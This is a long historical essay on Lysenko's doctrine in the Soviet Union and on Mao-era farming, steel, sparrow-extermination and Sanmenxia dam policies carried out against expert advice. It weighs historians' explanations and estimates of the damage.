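*Pravda* also printed Yuri Zhdanov's apology that day, *Zhdanov Letter to the Central Committee* (1948), which he had written to Stalin on 10 July. He confessed to having tried to reconcile two sides when one should have won. But he also told Stalin that Lysenko had not bred any important crop varieties and that his leadership of agricultural science was weak. He wrote that geneticists had come to him with improved varieties of buckwheat, hemp and citrus fruit that Lysenko's followers were keeping off the farms. Stalin therefore went ahead with the session three weeks after an official he liked had warned him in writing about Lysenko's practical record.

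The purge began two days later. The higher education minister ordered universities to dismiss everyone who had actively opposed Lysenko's biology. They dismissed 127 teachers that autumn, including 66 professors. In total, several thousand people lost their jobs, were demoted or had to give up senior positions, according to the geneticist Vladimir Strunnikov, who led an official commission on the history of Soviet genetics. Officials withdrew and destroyed textbooks, and they destroyed collections of mutant strains that geneticists used in their research. Prezent took over biology at Moscow University. Borinskaya and colleagues name three scientists who killed themselves in the aftermath.

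The Academy of Sciences carried out its own purge. Its president was the physicist Sergei Vavilov, Nikolai Vavilov's younger brother. *Party Control of Science* (1948), an Academy resolution of 26 August, condemned the Academy's institutes for supporting "formal-genetic pseudo-science". *Michurinist Biology* (1948), a decree of the same date, removed the head of the Academy's biology division and closed its cytogenetics laboratory, which studied chromosomes. Sergei Vavilov wrote in his diary that everything was "so sad and shameful", but his cooperation kept dismissals in the Academy below those in the universities.

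### Why Stalin banned genetics

Historians disagree about Stalin's reasons. David Joravsky and Loren Graham, American historians who published major studies around 1970, found little basis in Marxist philosophy for the common assumption that he was enforcing Marxism. Stalin's edits support them. So does his intervention in a dispute about linguistics in 1950, when he rejected Nikolai Marr's "new doctrine", which its followers presented as Marxist, in favour of the comparative linguistics that Western scholars also used. If he had been choosing the most Marxist theory in each subject, he would probably have kept Marr's.

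In *Stalinist Science* (1997), Nikolai Krementsov emphasizes the Cold War, arguing that Stalin wanted to show publicly that Soviet science differed from Western science. The timing fits, since Soviet universities taught genetics during the alliance with the West and stopped after it broke down. The Cold War also made it harder for geneticists to cite foreign opinion. But Stalin toned down the attacks on the West in Lysenko's report, and his decision about linguistics brought Soviet scholars closer to their Western colleagues.

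Kojevnikov thinks historians have paid too much attention to what Stalin wanted and too little to the scientists. Party officials had invited researchers to criticize one another, and rival groups used the opportunity to get politicians to settle their disputes. Lysenko did this better than the geneticists. He presented himself to Stalin as a loyal outsider persecuted by powerful biologists and an inexperienced official. Georgii Malenkov also gained from the affair, replacing his rival Andrei Zhdanov in the party Secretariat that July. This account explains how the dispute reached the Politburo and why the ban took the form of a scientific meeting, but not why Stalin preferred Lysenko. Stalin had already condemned the Weismannists in October 1947, more than five months before Yuri Zhdanov's lecture.

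Other historians point first to agriculture. Joravsky mainly blames political bosses who demanded quick results from farming and would not accept that they were failing. According to a summary of his book *The Lysenko Effect*, Roll-Hansen also blames the pressure for practical benefits, which he argues led Soviet biologists into wishful thinking. He does not consider Stalin's despotism the main cause. This explanation fits the early 1930s, when leading scientists praised vernalization, better than 1948, when so many biologists opposed Lysenko that Stalin had to intervene to save him. Borinskaya and colleagues add that after the famine of 1946–1947 the government needed someone to blame for the state of farming.

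Medvedev believes that Stalin's own convictions were decisive. Stalin expressed Lamarckian views as early as 1906, in the article *Anarchism or Socialism*. He had greenhouses built next to his country houses, grew lemons near Moscow and made visitors praise them. He also insisted that farmers plant lemon trees in Crimea, where frost killed the trees. In October 1948 he announced a plan to plant belts of forest across the dry southern steppe, in the hope that trees grown there from seed would adapt to the climate. Work on the plan stopped after he died.

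The letter and the edited report are strong evidence that Stalin believed in the inheritance of acquired traits, because he had no need to pretend in either. His belief explains which side he took, but not why he banned genetics in 1948. He had held it for over forty years, and for most of that time Soviet biologists could study and teach genetics. The famine, his hopes for the wheat, the Cold War and Lysenko's appeal for help all came within the two years before the ban. The documents do not show which of them mattered most.

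### Why the doctrine outlived Stalin

Stalin began to loosen Lysenko's hold on biology before he died. In his 1950 articles on linguistics, he wrote that no closed group of infallible leaders should control a science. *From Partiinost' to Nauchnost' and Not Quite Back Again* (Pollock 2009) describes harsh criticism of Lysenko within the Central Committee in the years that followed. Prezent lost his posts in 1951, though Pollock thinks this had more to do with a campaign against Jews than with biology. In 1952 the *Botanical Journal* published two articles attacking Lysenko's theory of how species form. Stalin might eventually have abandoned Lysenko, but he had not restored genetics when he died in March 1953.

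His successors eased censorship and political repression. In 1955 the biologists Vladimir Aleksandrov, Daniil Lebedev and Iurii Olenov used the opportunity to ask the party leadership to end Lysenko's domination of biology. More than 300 scientists signed their letter, which became known as the Letter of three hundred. The signatories included the physicists Lev Landau, Igor Tamm and Vitaly Ginzburg, who all later won Nobel prizes, and leaders of the nuclear and space programmes. By then Watson and Crick had described the structure of DNA, so even scientists in other fields could see that heredity had a physical basis.

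The letter partly succeeded. Lysenko lost the presidency of the agricultural academy in 1956. Institutes of physics opened genetics laboratories in 1956 and 1957, and the Academy of Sciences founded an Institute of Cytology and Genetics in Novosibirsk, in Siberia. But Khrushchev kept Lysenko as his personal adviser on farming, and criticizing Lysenko was still risky. In 1961 Lysenko became president of the agricultural academy again for about a year.

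Khrushchev supported Lysenko because he wanted larger harvests and Lysenko promised them. He had no known theory of heredity of his own to defend. Medvedev attributes the support to Khrushchev's impulsiveness and recalls his belief that farmers could grow maize near Arkhangelsk, close to the Arctic Circle. Pollock thinks Khrushchev was also trying to keep the party in charge of agricultural science, at a time when scientists in almost every other field were gaining the right to settle their own questions.

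By 1964 the Academy of Sciences was openly resisting. Its members elected new colleagues by secret ballot, and that June they rejected Nikolai Nuzhdin, an ally of Lysenko who had spoken at the 1948 session, after the physicist Andrei Sakharov argued against him. In July Khrushchev threatened to disband the Academy. He never did, because the Central Committee removed him from power in October. Khrushchev's power was therefore not entirely unchecked, but his colleagues could stop him only by deposing him, and they had many reasons for doing so besides biology.

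Lysenko then lost his government support, and genetics returned to schools and universities. Elsewhere in the Soviet bloc, criticism of his doctrine had already begun in Hungary in 1953, and Polish newspapers stopped promoting it after 1956. In Romania, the doctrine lasted until the mid-1960s. Governments that had adopted it to please Moscow had less reason to keep it after Stalin died.

In the Soviet Union, many of Lysenko's followers kept their jobs after 1964. Pavel Lobanov, who had chaired the 1948 session, ran the agricultural academy from 1965 to 1978. A tacit ban on criticizing Lysenko lasted until the mid-1980s. Many of those who taught the next generation of geneticists owed their careers to Lysenko, and the people who might have taught in their place had spent sixteen years in other work.

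### What it cost science and farming

The damage to science is fairly clear, although no single number can measure it. Soviet biologists lost contact with foreign colleagues while researchers elsewhere were discovering the structure of DNA and founding molecular biology. Borinskaya and colleagues say that Soviet biologists had to work with standards and methods at least half a century old, and believe that Russian biology still suffers because few young researchers received modern training.

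The harm to farming is much less certain. Borinskaya and colleagues say that the break with genetics damaged the country's food supply, but they give no estimate of the loss, and nobody seems to have measured it properly. To do so, researchers would have to estimate how much Soviet farms would have harvested if Stalin had not banned genetics, and separate the effects of Lysenko's methods from those of bad weather, low investment and collective farming.

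Some of the direct losses were probably small. Lysenko planned 100,000 hectares of branching wheat for 1951, and if the whole crop had failed, the country would have lost the harvest from about 0.1 percent of its grain land. Some good breeders also continued their work by pretending to follow Lysenko. Pavel Luk'ianenko, a former student of Vavilov, had used genetic methods to produce a high-yielding wheat that resisted rust, a fungal disease, but at the 1948 session he credited Michurin's biology.

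The greater harm may have come from crop varieties that nobody bred or that never reached farms. Suppose better breeding would have raised grain yields by half a percent a year. After sixteen years without it, the harvest would be nearly 8 percent smaller than it could have been. The half percent is only an assumption, and the true figure could be much lower if breeders like Luk'ianenko made up for most of the loss. Such a gradual loss would be hard to see in the harvest figures, because the weather changes them by more than that from one year to the next. Soviet leaders would also have found it harder to notice than a failed field of branching wheat, because they could not see varieties that had never been bred.

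### Lysenko's defenders in Russia

Since the early 2000s some Russian writers have tried to restore Lysenko's reputation. In 2014 his former student Pyotr Kononkov published *Two Worlds, Two Ideologies* with support from a Ministry of Culture programme. The book portrays geneticists as traitors and Lysenko as a patriot who saved the country from famine. The same year Lev Zhivotovsky, a biostatistician at the Russian Academy of Sciences' institute of genetics, presented Lysenko in *Unknown Lysenko* as a pioneer of epigenetics, the study of changes in gene activity that don't alter the DNA sequence.

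Zhivotovsky's claim sounds more plausible than Kononkov's. Vernalization does involve epigenetic changes, since cold alters the activity of genes that control flowering. But in the plants biologists have studied most closely, these changes are reset before the next generation, which needs its own period of cold. Lysenko had claimed the effect was permanent.

Russian geneticists and historians have published many critical replies to these books. Borinskaya and colleagues link the revival of Lysenko's biology to nostalgia for Stalin and anti-Western politics, and say most Russian scientists regard it as long dead. Lysenko still has sympathizers outside biology. In 2023 the journal of Kutafin Moscow State Law University reprinted part of his 1948 report, with an introduction that called his theory wrong but credited him with impressive successes and left the final judgment to history.

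## Farming, steel and dam building against advice in Mao's China

China adopted Lysenko's biology soon after the Communists came to power in 1949. According to *1952年的《科學通報》* (Gou and Hu [勾 and 胡], 2005), by 1952 the journal of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was responsible for reporting Soviet campaigns against scientific theories, which Chinese critics copied. That summer the *People's Daily* told biologists to follow Michurin, and universities stopped teaching ordinary genetics.

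China's ban on genetics was much shorter than the Soviet one. In 1956 Mao wanted more help from scientists, and Lysenko had just lost the presidency of the Soviet agricultural academy. The party announced that a hundred schools of thought could contend, and in August it let geneticists and followers of Lysenko argue for two weeks at a conference in Qingdao. Afterwards both groups could teach. When the Great Leap Forward began two years later, no official doctrine obliged Chinese plant breeders to agree with Lysenko, but they had other reasons to keep quiet.

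### The Anti-Rightist Campaign

In the spring of 1957 the party invited educated people to criticize it, and in June it turned on those who had done so. Some sociologists had used the period of openness to ask the government to restore their subject, which it had abolished in 1952. Hoshi (星, 2022) describes in *百花斉放・百家争鳴期の社会学者の発言に対する反右派闘争での批判（2）* how critics then accused them of opposing the party, the people and the Soviet Union and of serving imperialism.

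The party punished most "rightists" for political remarks, but a scientist could not easily tell which remarks were political. Mao believed that people with enough revolutionary spirit could overcome almost any material obstacle. Schmalzer (2019) explains in *China's Great Leap Famine* that anyone who doubted a field could produce ten times its usual harvest therefore seemed to be doubting the people, and risked being labelled a "rightist" or "counter-revolutionary". She cites an August 1957 *People's Daily* article about a county in Shanxi where 90 percent of collective farm members had complained of a grain shortage. After "education and discussion", only 10 percent still said they were short, which the newspaper presented as a success. Officials were treating the technical question of how much grain the county had as a test of people's attitudes.

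The pressure also came from below. In 1958 a group of medical students in Zhejiang published a denunciation of their professor Cai Bao's "bourgeois worldview" in their college's journal. They thanked him for his decades of teaching and offered the criticism as a modest gift. In a history of such campaigns, Hu Huakai (胡化凯, 2020) finds that attacks on "bourgeois" science peaked in the early 1950s, the late 1950s and the Cultural Revolution. The party leadership tried to stop them in 1956, before the Great Leap Forward, and again in 1961, after it, with limited effect.

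Political campaigns also reached farmers. Schmalzer notes that some historians regard a 1957 "socialist education" campaign as the extension of the Anti-Rightist Campaign to the villages. By spring 1958, agronomists and experienced farmers both had good reason not to contradict an official about how to grow wheat.

### Close planting

In 1958 Mao drew up eight rules for farming, covering soil, fertilizer, water, seed, spacing, pests, tools and management. Most were ordinary good advice, and the harm came mainly from the rules on spacing and soil, which officials turned into orders to plant extremely densely and plough extremely deep.

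Planting more closely was sensible up to a point. Many Chinese farmers sowed more thinly than they needed to, and fields with plenty of manure and water could support more plants. Agronomists recommended what they called rational close planting. But in 1958 officials in many places ordered farmers to use several times the usual amount of seed, far more than trials had supported.

Plants of the same species compete especially hard because they need the same things at the same time. Wheat plants in a crowded field all send roots to the same depth for water and nitrogen and need the most light in the same few weeks. They shade one another and grow tall and thin, so wind and rain flatten them more easily. Damp air stays between the stems and helps fungi spread. Many plants survive but never form a proper ear.

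In a simple model, the harvest as a share of the best possible is 4*d*/(1+*d*)², where *d* is the planting density divided by the best density. (Real curves differ with the crop and the soil, but many have this general shape.) A farmer who plants at half or twice the best density gets 89 percent of the best harvest. At four times the best density, the harvest falls to 64 percent.

The extra seed, which is grain people could have eaten, makes this much worse. A field that needs 100 kilograms of wheat seed at the best density might produce 800 kilograms of grain, which leaves the farmer 700 after he sets aside seed for the next year. At four times the density, he sows 400 kilograms and harvests 512, which leaves 112 if he has to sow the same amount again. At eight times the density, he sows 800 kilograms and harvests less than 400.

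Lysenko denied that plants of the same species compete with each other, and taught that when seedlings in a dense clump die, they die for the good of the rest. He had recommended planting oaks in clusters in Stalin's forest belts on this basis. Mao reportedly said something similar about crops, that they grow more easily in company.

Lysenko's influence on the orders of 1958 is harder to judge. Chinese officials knew his theory, which gave them a scientific-sounding reason to ignore the usual limits on planting density. But Chinese farmers with record harvests had been promoting closer planting for years, and local officials were competing to report the biggest harvest. Lysenko probably had more influence on how densely officials had crops planted than on the initial decision to plant more closely.

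Qian Xuesen, a scientist with no connection to Lysenko, also encouraged Mao. Qian was a great rocket engineer who had trained in the United States, but agriculture was outside his field. In June 1958 he wrote in a newspaper that if plants could use 30 percent of the sunlight falling on a field, harvests could be more than twenty times as large as the very high ones already being reported. His arithmetic was correct, but the 30 percent was impossible, since crops usually store about 1 percent of the sun's energy and the theoretical limit for wheat and rice is about 5 percent.

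Mao began to retreat within a year. On 29 April 1959 he wrote to local officials that rigid orders from above to plant closely were useless and did great harm, and told them to settle the spacing with experienced farmers. But he put much of the blame on young officials and higher offices. The pressure for miraculous harvests returned that autumn, after he had defeated his critics in the party leadership.

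Close planting at these densities was unsound. Any commune could have tested it fairly and cheaply by sowing a few strips at different densities and weighing the grain a season later. Bramall, in *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962*, lists dense planting among the causes of the fall in grain output, along with attempts to grow two rice crops a year and to plant wheat on land that farmers had used to store water over the winter. He does not estimate how much of the loss each one caused.

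### Deep ploughing

Deep ploughing was also based on a technique that works. Years of ploughing to the same depth can leave a hard layer underneath, and breaking it up lets roots and water through. Terentii Maltsev, a Soviet farmer whom Lysenko praised, had developed a method of loosening the soil deeply every few years without turning it over. In May 1958 the party secretary of Changge county in Henan told a party congress about the county's deep ploughing, and Mao was enthusiastic.

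In August the party leadership ordered farms across the country to plough at least a third of a metre deep, and twice as deep on the plots meant for the highest yields. Some places dug more than a metre deep. Much of this work turned the soil upside down, which Maltsev had taken care to avoid.

The top 15 centimetres or so of a field are the most valuable part, because dead roots, leaves and manure collect there, and bacteria and fungi break them down into nutrients that plants can use. The subsoil contains much less organic matter and is often dense or salty. Suppose the top 15 centimetres contain 2 percent organic matter and the next 45 contain 0.5 percent. If farmers mix the whole 60 centimetres evenly, the new surface layer contains less than 0.9 percent. If they turn it completely over, seedlings start in soil with 0.5 percent, and their young roots can't reach the good soil. Farmers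 can repair this with manure, but it takes years.

The work was also enormous. Digging over one hectare to a depth of 60 centimetres means moving 6,000 cubic metres of earth, which would take a strong person 1,200 days at five cubic metres a day. A farmer with an ox and an ordinary plough can prepare a hectare in less than a week.

Like close planting, deep ploughing was unsound at the depths officials demanded. Its link to Lysenko's circle is even weaker, because Chinese officials adopted the name of Maltsev's technique but often did the opposite. Few specialists objected in public in 1958, though many farmers quietly ploughed less deeply than they were told to.

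Both methods may have done the most harm on fields where nobody used them, because Mao and other leaders expected yields to rise so much that China would soon need less farmland. The area under grain fell by about 9 percent between 1958 and 1959. Bramall reports that the economist Y. Y. Kueh estimated that bad weather explains barely 20 percent of the fall in output in 1960 and 1961, and that the main cause was the policy of reducing sown area. Bramall doubts Kueh's method, because provincial weather figures can hide a flood at one end of a province and a drought at the other, but he also finds only a minor role for weather in his own county figures for Sichuan.

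### Backyard furnaces

Mao wanted China to overtake Britain in steel within fifteen years. In August 1958 the leadership set a target of 10.7 million tonnes for that year, double the 1957 output, although eight months had already passed. The large steelworks couldn't expand that quickly, so the party told communes, schools and offices to build small furnaces of brick and clay.

There were arguments for making iron in small furnaces. China was short of money and machinery but had hundreds of millions of workers. People in some districts had made iron this way for centuries, and where they had good ore, suitable fuel and skilled ironworkers, they could still make usable metal for pots and ploughs. The party extended the method to places that had none of these.

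Iron ore is mostly iron combined with oxygen. In a furnace, burning fuel produces carbon monoxide, which removes the oxygen. Limestone combines with the sand and clay in the ore to form a liquid slag that workers can pour off. The process needs a steady temperature of well over 1,000 degrees and a strong blast of air. In small furnaces with hand-worked bellows, the heat kept dropping, so slag stayed mixed with the metal. Many people burned raw coal, whose sulphur passed into the iron and made it crack when hammered.

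Even a furnace that worked well made pig iron, which contains around 4 percent carbon and breaks easily. Making steel requires burning out most of that carbon in a second, closely controlled process. Villagers who had no ore melted down cooking pots, door hinges and farm tools to meet their quotas, and the metal they produced was worse than what they had melted.

Any metallurgist could have explained these problems. But the minister of metallurgy encouraged the high targets, and an engineer who objected after 1957 would have contradicted both his minister and Mao. The government announced that China had made 11 million tonnes of steel in 1958. It later admitted that about 3 million tonnes of this, from the small furnaces, were unfit for industry.

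The loss of labour did more harm than the loss of metal. According to official figures, 90 million people worked on the steel campaign at its height in the autumn, when the crops were ripe. Villages had spare workers for much of the year, but none at harvest time. Suppose a village of 100 workers needs 20 days to bring in its rice. If 30 of them leave for the furnaces, the rest will harvest only 70 percent in that time and need almost nine more days to finish. Meanwhile the ripe grain falls to the ground, sprouts in the rain or is eaten by birds. The crop of 1958 grew well, but much of it never reached a granary. Bramall includes the transfer of labour from farming to steel among the main causes of the drop in output.

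The furnaces were another unsound method. In July 1959 Mao told other leaders that the steel target had been his decision and that he was mainly to blame for mobilizing 90 million people to meet it. He said he had not realized that coal and iron need vehicles to move them, which his economic planners could have told him. By then the party had abandoned most of the crudest furnaces and lowered the steel target for 1959. It corrected this error faster than most of the others, but too late for the harvest.

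### The warning about sparrows

The party's grain plans made sparrows a target. According to Geng, the leadership set goals late in 1955 for 1967 harvests of about 3,000 kilograms of grain per hectare in the north, 3,750 in the middle of the country and 6,000 in the south. To meet these goals, southern farmers would have to grow two rice crops a year where many had grown one. The early crop often rotted in the cold, and when it ripened, sparrows gathered on it because little else was ripe. Officials near Changsha had complained in 1954 that the birds damaged 35 percent of the ears. Geng thinks such reports exaggerated the damage, since sparrows were a convenient excuse for a plan that was going badly.

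Scientists at the Academy estimated that one sparrow ate about three litres (roughly 2 kilograms) of grain a year. If there were two billion sparrows, killing them all would save about 4 million tonnes, or 2 percent of the harvest. This would have been a real gain for a poor country, provided that the birds did nothing useful.

The government may have heard that sparrows eat insects before it ordered their extermination. *除四害 麻雀遭殃* (2015), an essay on the website China in Perspective, says that an agriculture ministry official consulted the ornithologist Zheng Zuoxin while the plan was being drafted. Zheng replied that there was little Chinese research on the question. He said that sparrows did harm at harvest time but ate many insects while raising their young, and that the government ought to prevent the damage instead of exterminating the birds. The essay is a weak source because it quotes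 unnamed documents. If it is right, Zheng was more cautious in private than in his *People's Daily* article of January 1956.

That autumn the Chinese Zoological Society discussed the matter at a congress in Qingdao. According to the same essay, many members did not want to speak because the decision had come from Mao and the party leadership, but several said plainly that sparrows were not pests. The congress took place before the Anti-Rightist Campaign, during the most open period of the decade.

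Zhu Xi, who had warned of what happened in Prussia, was an expert on how eggs develop, not on birds. The historian Lin Mengyue (2024) shows that he thought cooperation mattered more than competition between members of a species and that he defended Lamarck against critics, which put him closer to Lysenko than to most geneticists. In 1959 a critic attacked one of his books as an insult to Darwin and Marx, and Zhu had to write a self-criticism, but he remained director of his institute until he died in 1962. Red Guards or others smashed his gravestone during the Cultural Revolution. Zhu was right about sparrows because he looked at what had happened elsewhere, and his theory of evolution had little to do with it.

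The full campaign began in 1958. On 27 April people in Shanghai drummed, shouted and waved flags from before dawn, and the city reported more than 250,000 birds and eggs destroyed. *Ornithology in the People's Republic of China (PRC)* (Grimm, 1979) cites the writer Han Suyin, according to whom people in Beijing killed 800,000 birds in three days. Geng reports that more than two thousand scientists and staff of the Academy took part. Zheng directed them and chased birds himself, and Qian Xuesen was at his post before five in the morning. Any disagreement among Chinese scientists about sparrows would have been hard for a foreign visitor to detect.

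Evgenii Shergalin remarked in a Russian bird journal (2015) that the campaign had its own Vavilovs and Lysenkos. The comparison fits Zhu better than it fits Zheng, who at least tested his views by studying what sparrows ate, which Lysenko would not have done.

### How much damage did the campaign do?

In 1959 insects stripped the trees in many Chinese cities, and farmers reported outbreaks in the fields. But the harvest was failing for many reasons, so these reports cannot show how much the loss of the sparrows contributed. Frank and colleagues try to separate its effect from those of the other causes.

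Nobody counted sparrows in the 1950s, and the official figure of two billion killed came from officials who gained by exaggerating. The researchers instead estimated how well each county suited sparrows, because counties with more sparrows had more to lose from the killing. They based the estimates on modern birdwatchers' sightings and data on climate, soil and altitude. They took harvest figures from histories that local committees compiled in the 1990s, when nobody had a quota to meet. The sample has 421 counties that grew rice and 495 that grew wheat.

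They then compared changes over time. Suppose two counties each harvest 100 tonnes before the campaign. Afterwards, the county with few sparrows harvests 80 tonnes and the county with many sparrows harvests 70. Bad weather, communal kitchens and missing workers could explain the 20 tonnes that both lost, but they don't explain the extra 10 tonnes lost in the second county unless they were worse there. The researchers attribute that difference to killing the sparrows. Before 1958, harvests in the two kinds of county had followed similar trends, with no sign that those with many sparrows were already falling behind.

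From 1958 to 1961, a county whose suitability was one standard deviation higher lost an extra 5.3 percent of its rice and 8.7 percent of its wheat. Sweet potatoes, which grow underground and suffer less from locusts, did better in the same counties. This is consistent with insects causing the damage, but the government also began letting families grow sweet potatoes for themselves after 1960.

The losses across the counties add up to 27 million tonnes of rice and wheat in three years, or 19.6 percent of the national fall. That is about 9 million tonnes a year, more than twice what the Academy estimated the sparrows would have eaten.

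The loss could be this large because insects multiply. Frank and colleagues illustrate this with a standard model of predators and prey. When the two are in balance, predators eat insects as fast as new insects hatch. If people kill a fifth of the predators, a fifth of the births are no longer offset, and the insect population starts to grow, first slowly and then faster. In 2,000 simulations, killing between 1 and 20 percent of the predators raised crop damage by up to 40 percent. The researchers don't treat these results as forecasts, but the simulations show that a modest loss of predators could be enough to cause a loss this large.

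Insects and the government's higher grain quotas both contributed to deaths in the same counties. In 1960, a county one standard deviation above another in suitability for sparrows had 3.3 more deaths per 1,000 people, when the average death rate was 33.9 per 1,000. The researchers used such differences from 1959 to 1961 to estimate nearly two million deaths, about 6.5 percent of the famine's total. They think the loss of the sparrows would probably not have killed so many people if the state had taken less grain.

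There are several reasons for caution:

- **Overzealous officials.** Counties with many sparrows may also have had officials who carried out every other policy more harshly. One of the researchers, Shaoda Wang, says in VoxDev's *The Four Pests campaign and China's Great Famine* (2026) that there is no obvious reason why they should. The study does control for communal dining, steel production, the killing of cattle and the Anti-Rightist Campaign, but only by province. Bramall found that death rates in Sichuan varied enormously from one county to the next, which he attributes to local officials. If that variation had nothing to do with sparrow habitat, it makes the estimates less precise without making them too high or too low.
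- **The wrong bird.** Frank and colleagues describe the house sparrow as the dominant species. Grimm writes that the Chinese were killing the Eurasian tree sparrow, and Zheng's study of 1957 was of that bird too. House sparrows live mostly in the far west and north-east of China. If the researchers mapped the habitat of the house sparrow, their measure would be a poor guide to where the campaign did most harm. The provinces that scored higher did tend to report more sparrows killed per square kilometre, which is some reassurance, but the relationship is loose.
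- **No count of insects.** Nobody recorded pest outbreaks county by county, so the study cannot show directly that more insects appeared where more sparrows had lived.
- **The step from counties to the country.** A comparison between counties shows only that some lost more than others. To get a national total, the researchers assume that a county with no sparrow habitat lost nothing and that losses rise in a straight line from there.

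The estimate of deaths is less certain than the estimate of crop losses. With the full range of suitability scores, the effect on deaths across 1958 to 1961 is indistinguishable from zero. The effect is clear in 1960, and also over the whole period when counties are split into high- and low-suitability groups. It is reasonable to conclude that the campaign noticeably reduced the harvest and that many people died as a result, but the figure of two million could be wrong by a wide margin.

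### How Mao called off the hunt

By the second half of 1959 the biologists could cite the insects as a new argument for sparing sparrows. At the end of November Mao circulated a report from Zhang Jingfu, who headed the party organization in the Academy of Sciences. The Academy held two meetings on sparrows in the next six weeks and set up a research group under the biologist Tong Dizhou. On 18 March 1960 Mao wrote that people should stop killing sparrows and kill bedbugs instead, and the national legislature changed the official list of pests in April.

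The report was tactful enough that Mao could change the policy without admitting it had been wrong. As Geng summarizes it, the harm depended on place and season, and some scientists preferred to speak of eliminating sparrow damage rather than sparrows. Many biologists thought the party's revised farm programme of 1957 was quite suitable, but some cities had not carried it out properly. The advice was close to what Zheng is supposed to have told the ministry in 1955.

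In 1960 the vice-premier Tan Zhenlin called the campaign's achievements more than clear and said that yields had been growing steadily, although they were collapsing. According to a popular story, China then had to import 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union. Frank and colleagues repeat the story but could not find formal confirmation.

Mao dismissed a warning about killing sparrows. He could have tried the policy in one province while biologists did the research they had asked for. But he corrected the mistake much faster than Soviet leaders corrected theirs over Lysenko. It helped that he didn't have to give up a theory or concede to a rival, and that he could replace sparrows with bedbugs and keep four pests on the campaign's list.

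### The Sanmenxia dam

The Yellow River had flooded the plains of northern China for thousands of years, and the government wanted to control it. In 1955 the national legislature approved a plan centred on a large dam at Sanmenxia, in Henan. An institute in Leningrad designed the dam, which was meant to hold back floods, irrigate the fields downstream and supply more than a million kilowatts of electricity.

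The difficulty was silt. The river crosses a plateau of soft, wind-blown soil and carried about 1.6 billion tonnes of it a year, far more than any river the Soviet engineers had dammed. When a river enters a reservoir, it slows down and drops its silt. The planners knew this, but they expected terraces and new trees on the plateau to halve the silt within about fifteen years. They also planned a reservoir that would have held around 65 billion cubic metres at its full design level. A year's silt takes up about 1.2 billion cubic metres, so even with no improvement upstream, the reservoir would have taken over fifty years to fill with silt.

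Huang Wanli, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing with a doctorate from the University of Illinois, thought this calculation overlooked where the silt would settle. Silt settles first at the upper end of a reservoir, where the current slows, rather than evenly across the floor. At Sanmenxia the upper end was near Tongguan, where the Wei River joins the Yellow River. Huang expected the riverbed there to rise and the Wei to back up, moving the floods that threatened Henan upstream to the rich farmland around Xi'an. In June 1957 the water ministry brought about 70 specialists together to discuss the design. Huang argued against building the dam at all, but said that if the government insisted, it should at least leave openings at the bottom to let silt through. Another engineer, Wen Shanzhang, wanted a much lower reservoir for the same reason. Most of the others supported the Soviet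 design.

The government went ahead. It kept the water lower than the Soviet engineers had intended, partly because officials in Shaanxi province objected to losing so much farmland. But the builders sealed the openings at the bottom of the dam with concrete.

The reservoir began to fill in September 1960. In the first eighteen months it trapped over 90 percent of the silt that entered it, and the riverbed at Tongguan rose by about 4.5 metres. The Wei River backed up and flooded farmland, as Huang had predicted. Because the water level was low, the reservoir could hold only about 10 billion cubic metres, and silt filled about two-fifths of that within four years.

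In March 1962 the operators stopped storing water and began letting floods run through. In December 1964 the prime minister, Zhou Enlai, called a conference that decided to dig two tunnels around the dam and turn four of the pipes meant for turbines into silt outlets. This was not enough, so engineers reopened eight of the sealed openings in the early 1970s. They had to install generators with less than a quarter of the planned capacity. Since then the operators have stored water in the dry season, when the river is fairly clear, and released it with its silt during the summer floods.

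The dam is harder to classify than the sparrow campaign or the furnaces. Mao's government had a detailed design from experienced engineers, and most of the Chinese specialists it consulted agreed with them. Huang was right, but a professor who disagrees with everybody else is usually wrong, so a leader who isn't an engineer usually does well to follow the majority. On this view, Sanmenxia belongs with the cases in which a ruler follows his experts and the experts are mistaken.

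The agreement among the Chinese specialists is weaker evidence than it looks, though. The legislature had already approved the dam, construction had begun two months before the meeting, and praising Soviet technology was a political duty. The meeting opened on 10 June 1957, two days after the *People's Daily* published the editorial that launched the Anti-Rightist Campaign. Huang was soon labelled a rightist, and he kept the label until 1980. The immediate reason was that he had irritated Mao with a short story mocking Beijing's badly built roads, but other engineers could not be sure that his opposition to the dam had played no part.

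The designers in Leningrad faced none of this pressure and seem to have believed in their plan. So the government probably would have received the same main recommendation even if every Chinese engineer had felt free to speak. It would have heard more objections, and perhaps left the bottom openings in place, as Huang had asked. In that narrower sense it dismissed a warning, but operators changed course eighteen months after the reservoir began to fill. Nobody could blame a rising riverbed on saboteurs or conceal it in a report, as they could a poor harvest.

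The rebuilding reduced the damage but did not undo it, and the Wei's riverbed stayed high. After the river flooded again in 2003, Zhang Guangdou, an engineer who had worked on the project in the 1950s, said publicly that building the dam had been a mistake.

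## Why the Great Leap Forward was not stopped in time

Mao's government took longer to correct the Great Leap Forward than it did to correct the dam at Sanmenxia. People in parts of Sichuan and Gansu were dying of hunger by the end of 1958, but the government organized no nationwide relief until early 1961. By then more than fifteen million people had died, according to *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016). Ignorance of farming may help to explain the orders to plant crops close together or kill sparrows, but it cannot explain the delay in organizing relief.

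### Competing to report record harvests

In 1956 Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, who ran economic planning, resisted Mao's demands for faster growth. Mao attacked them at a series of conferences in early 1958, and both confessed to excessive caution. The party also removed Pan Fusheng, the cautious leader of Henan province, and promoted Ke Qingshi, the party leader in Shanghai and a strong supporter of Mao, to the Politburo. Other provincial leaders could see that they were more likely to advance by supporting Mao than by urging caution.

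That summer local officials began competing to announce record yields, which they called "sputniks" after the Soviet satellite. On 8 June a commune in Henan claimed a wheat harvest of about 15,000 kilograms per hectare, five times the party's goal for northern China in 1967. By late September officials in Qinghai were claiming 64,000. The claimed record for rice rose from about 25,000 kilograms per hectare in July to more than 450,000 in September, or 45 kilograms of grain per square metre. Each of the 22 provinces for which Fan and colleagues have figures overstated its harvest for 1958. Jilin exaggerated by 13 percent, while Sichuan reported twice what it had grown and Shandong four times.

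James Kung and Shuo Chen (2011) tested whether ambition made officials harsher. They compared provinces whose leaders were full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces whose leaders were only alternate (non-voting) members. An alternate could hope to become a full member, but a full member had little chance of reaching the Politburo, so alternates had more to gain from impressing Mao. In provinces led by alternates, the state took about 3 percentage points more of the harvest. Kung and Chen attribute about 17 percent of the excess death rate to this difference in rank. But the party did not assign ranks at random, so alternates may have differed from full members in other ways.

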